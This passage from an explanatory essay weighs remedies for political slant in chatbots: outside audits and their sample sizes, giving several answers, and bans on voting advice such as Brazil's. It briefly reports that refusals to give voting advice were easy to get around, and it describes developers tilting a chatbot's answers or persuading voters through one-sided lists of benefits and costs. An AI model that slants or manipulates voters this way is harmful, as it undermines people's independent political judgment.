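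The evidence for outside audits is stronger, since researchers and journalists have used them to find problems, including the changes to Grok. But small audits can detect only large changes. If a developer raised the share of its model's answers that favour one side from 50% to 55%, an auditor would need about 1,600 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can easily collect that many, and have collected far larger samples of chatbots' answers about elections.

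Collecting enough answers won't help if the auditor always asks in the same way. The studies of slant suggest varying the wording, the language and the apparent politics of the user. Auditors also need to test the version voters use, because a chatbot with access to someone's earlier conversations may answer that person differently. Auditors can't see those conversations without the user's permission, so an audit can miss a slant that appears only in personalised answers.

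A chatbot could also give several answers, by telling Ana which values of *w* would justify a "yes" and giving the strongest case for and against a lower *w*. The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect, such as the correlation Conlon and Schwardmann found between hearing more opposing considerations and moving closer to the other side. The developer would still choose which answers to include, and offering only different values of *w* would leave out Ana's view if she thinks the state should not set wages at all.

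Chatbots can prevent deference most directly by declining to give a verdict, and Brazil's electoral court has banned them from giving voting advice. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* argues that the ban goes too far, because chatbots could give voters information suited to their interests and knowledge. NPR's test before the 2026 midterms also showed that refusals were easy to get around.

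Even if a chatbot always refused to tell Ana how to vote, its developer would lose only part of its influence, because the chatbot could still describe ten benefits of the measure and one cost. Most of the persuasion that Gallegos and colleagues measured didn't depend on the AI's name, and a ban on verdicts wouldn't prevent that kind of persuasion.
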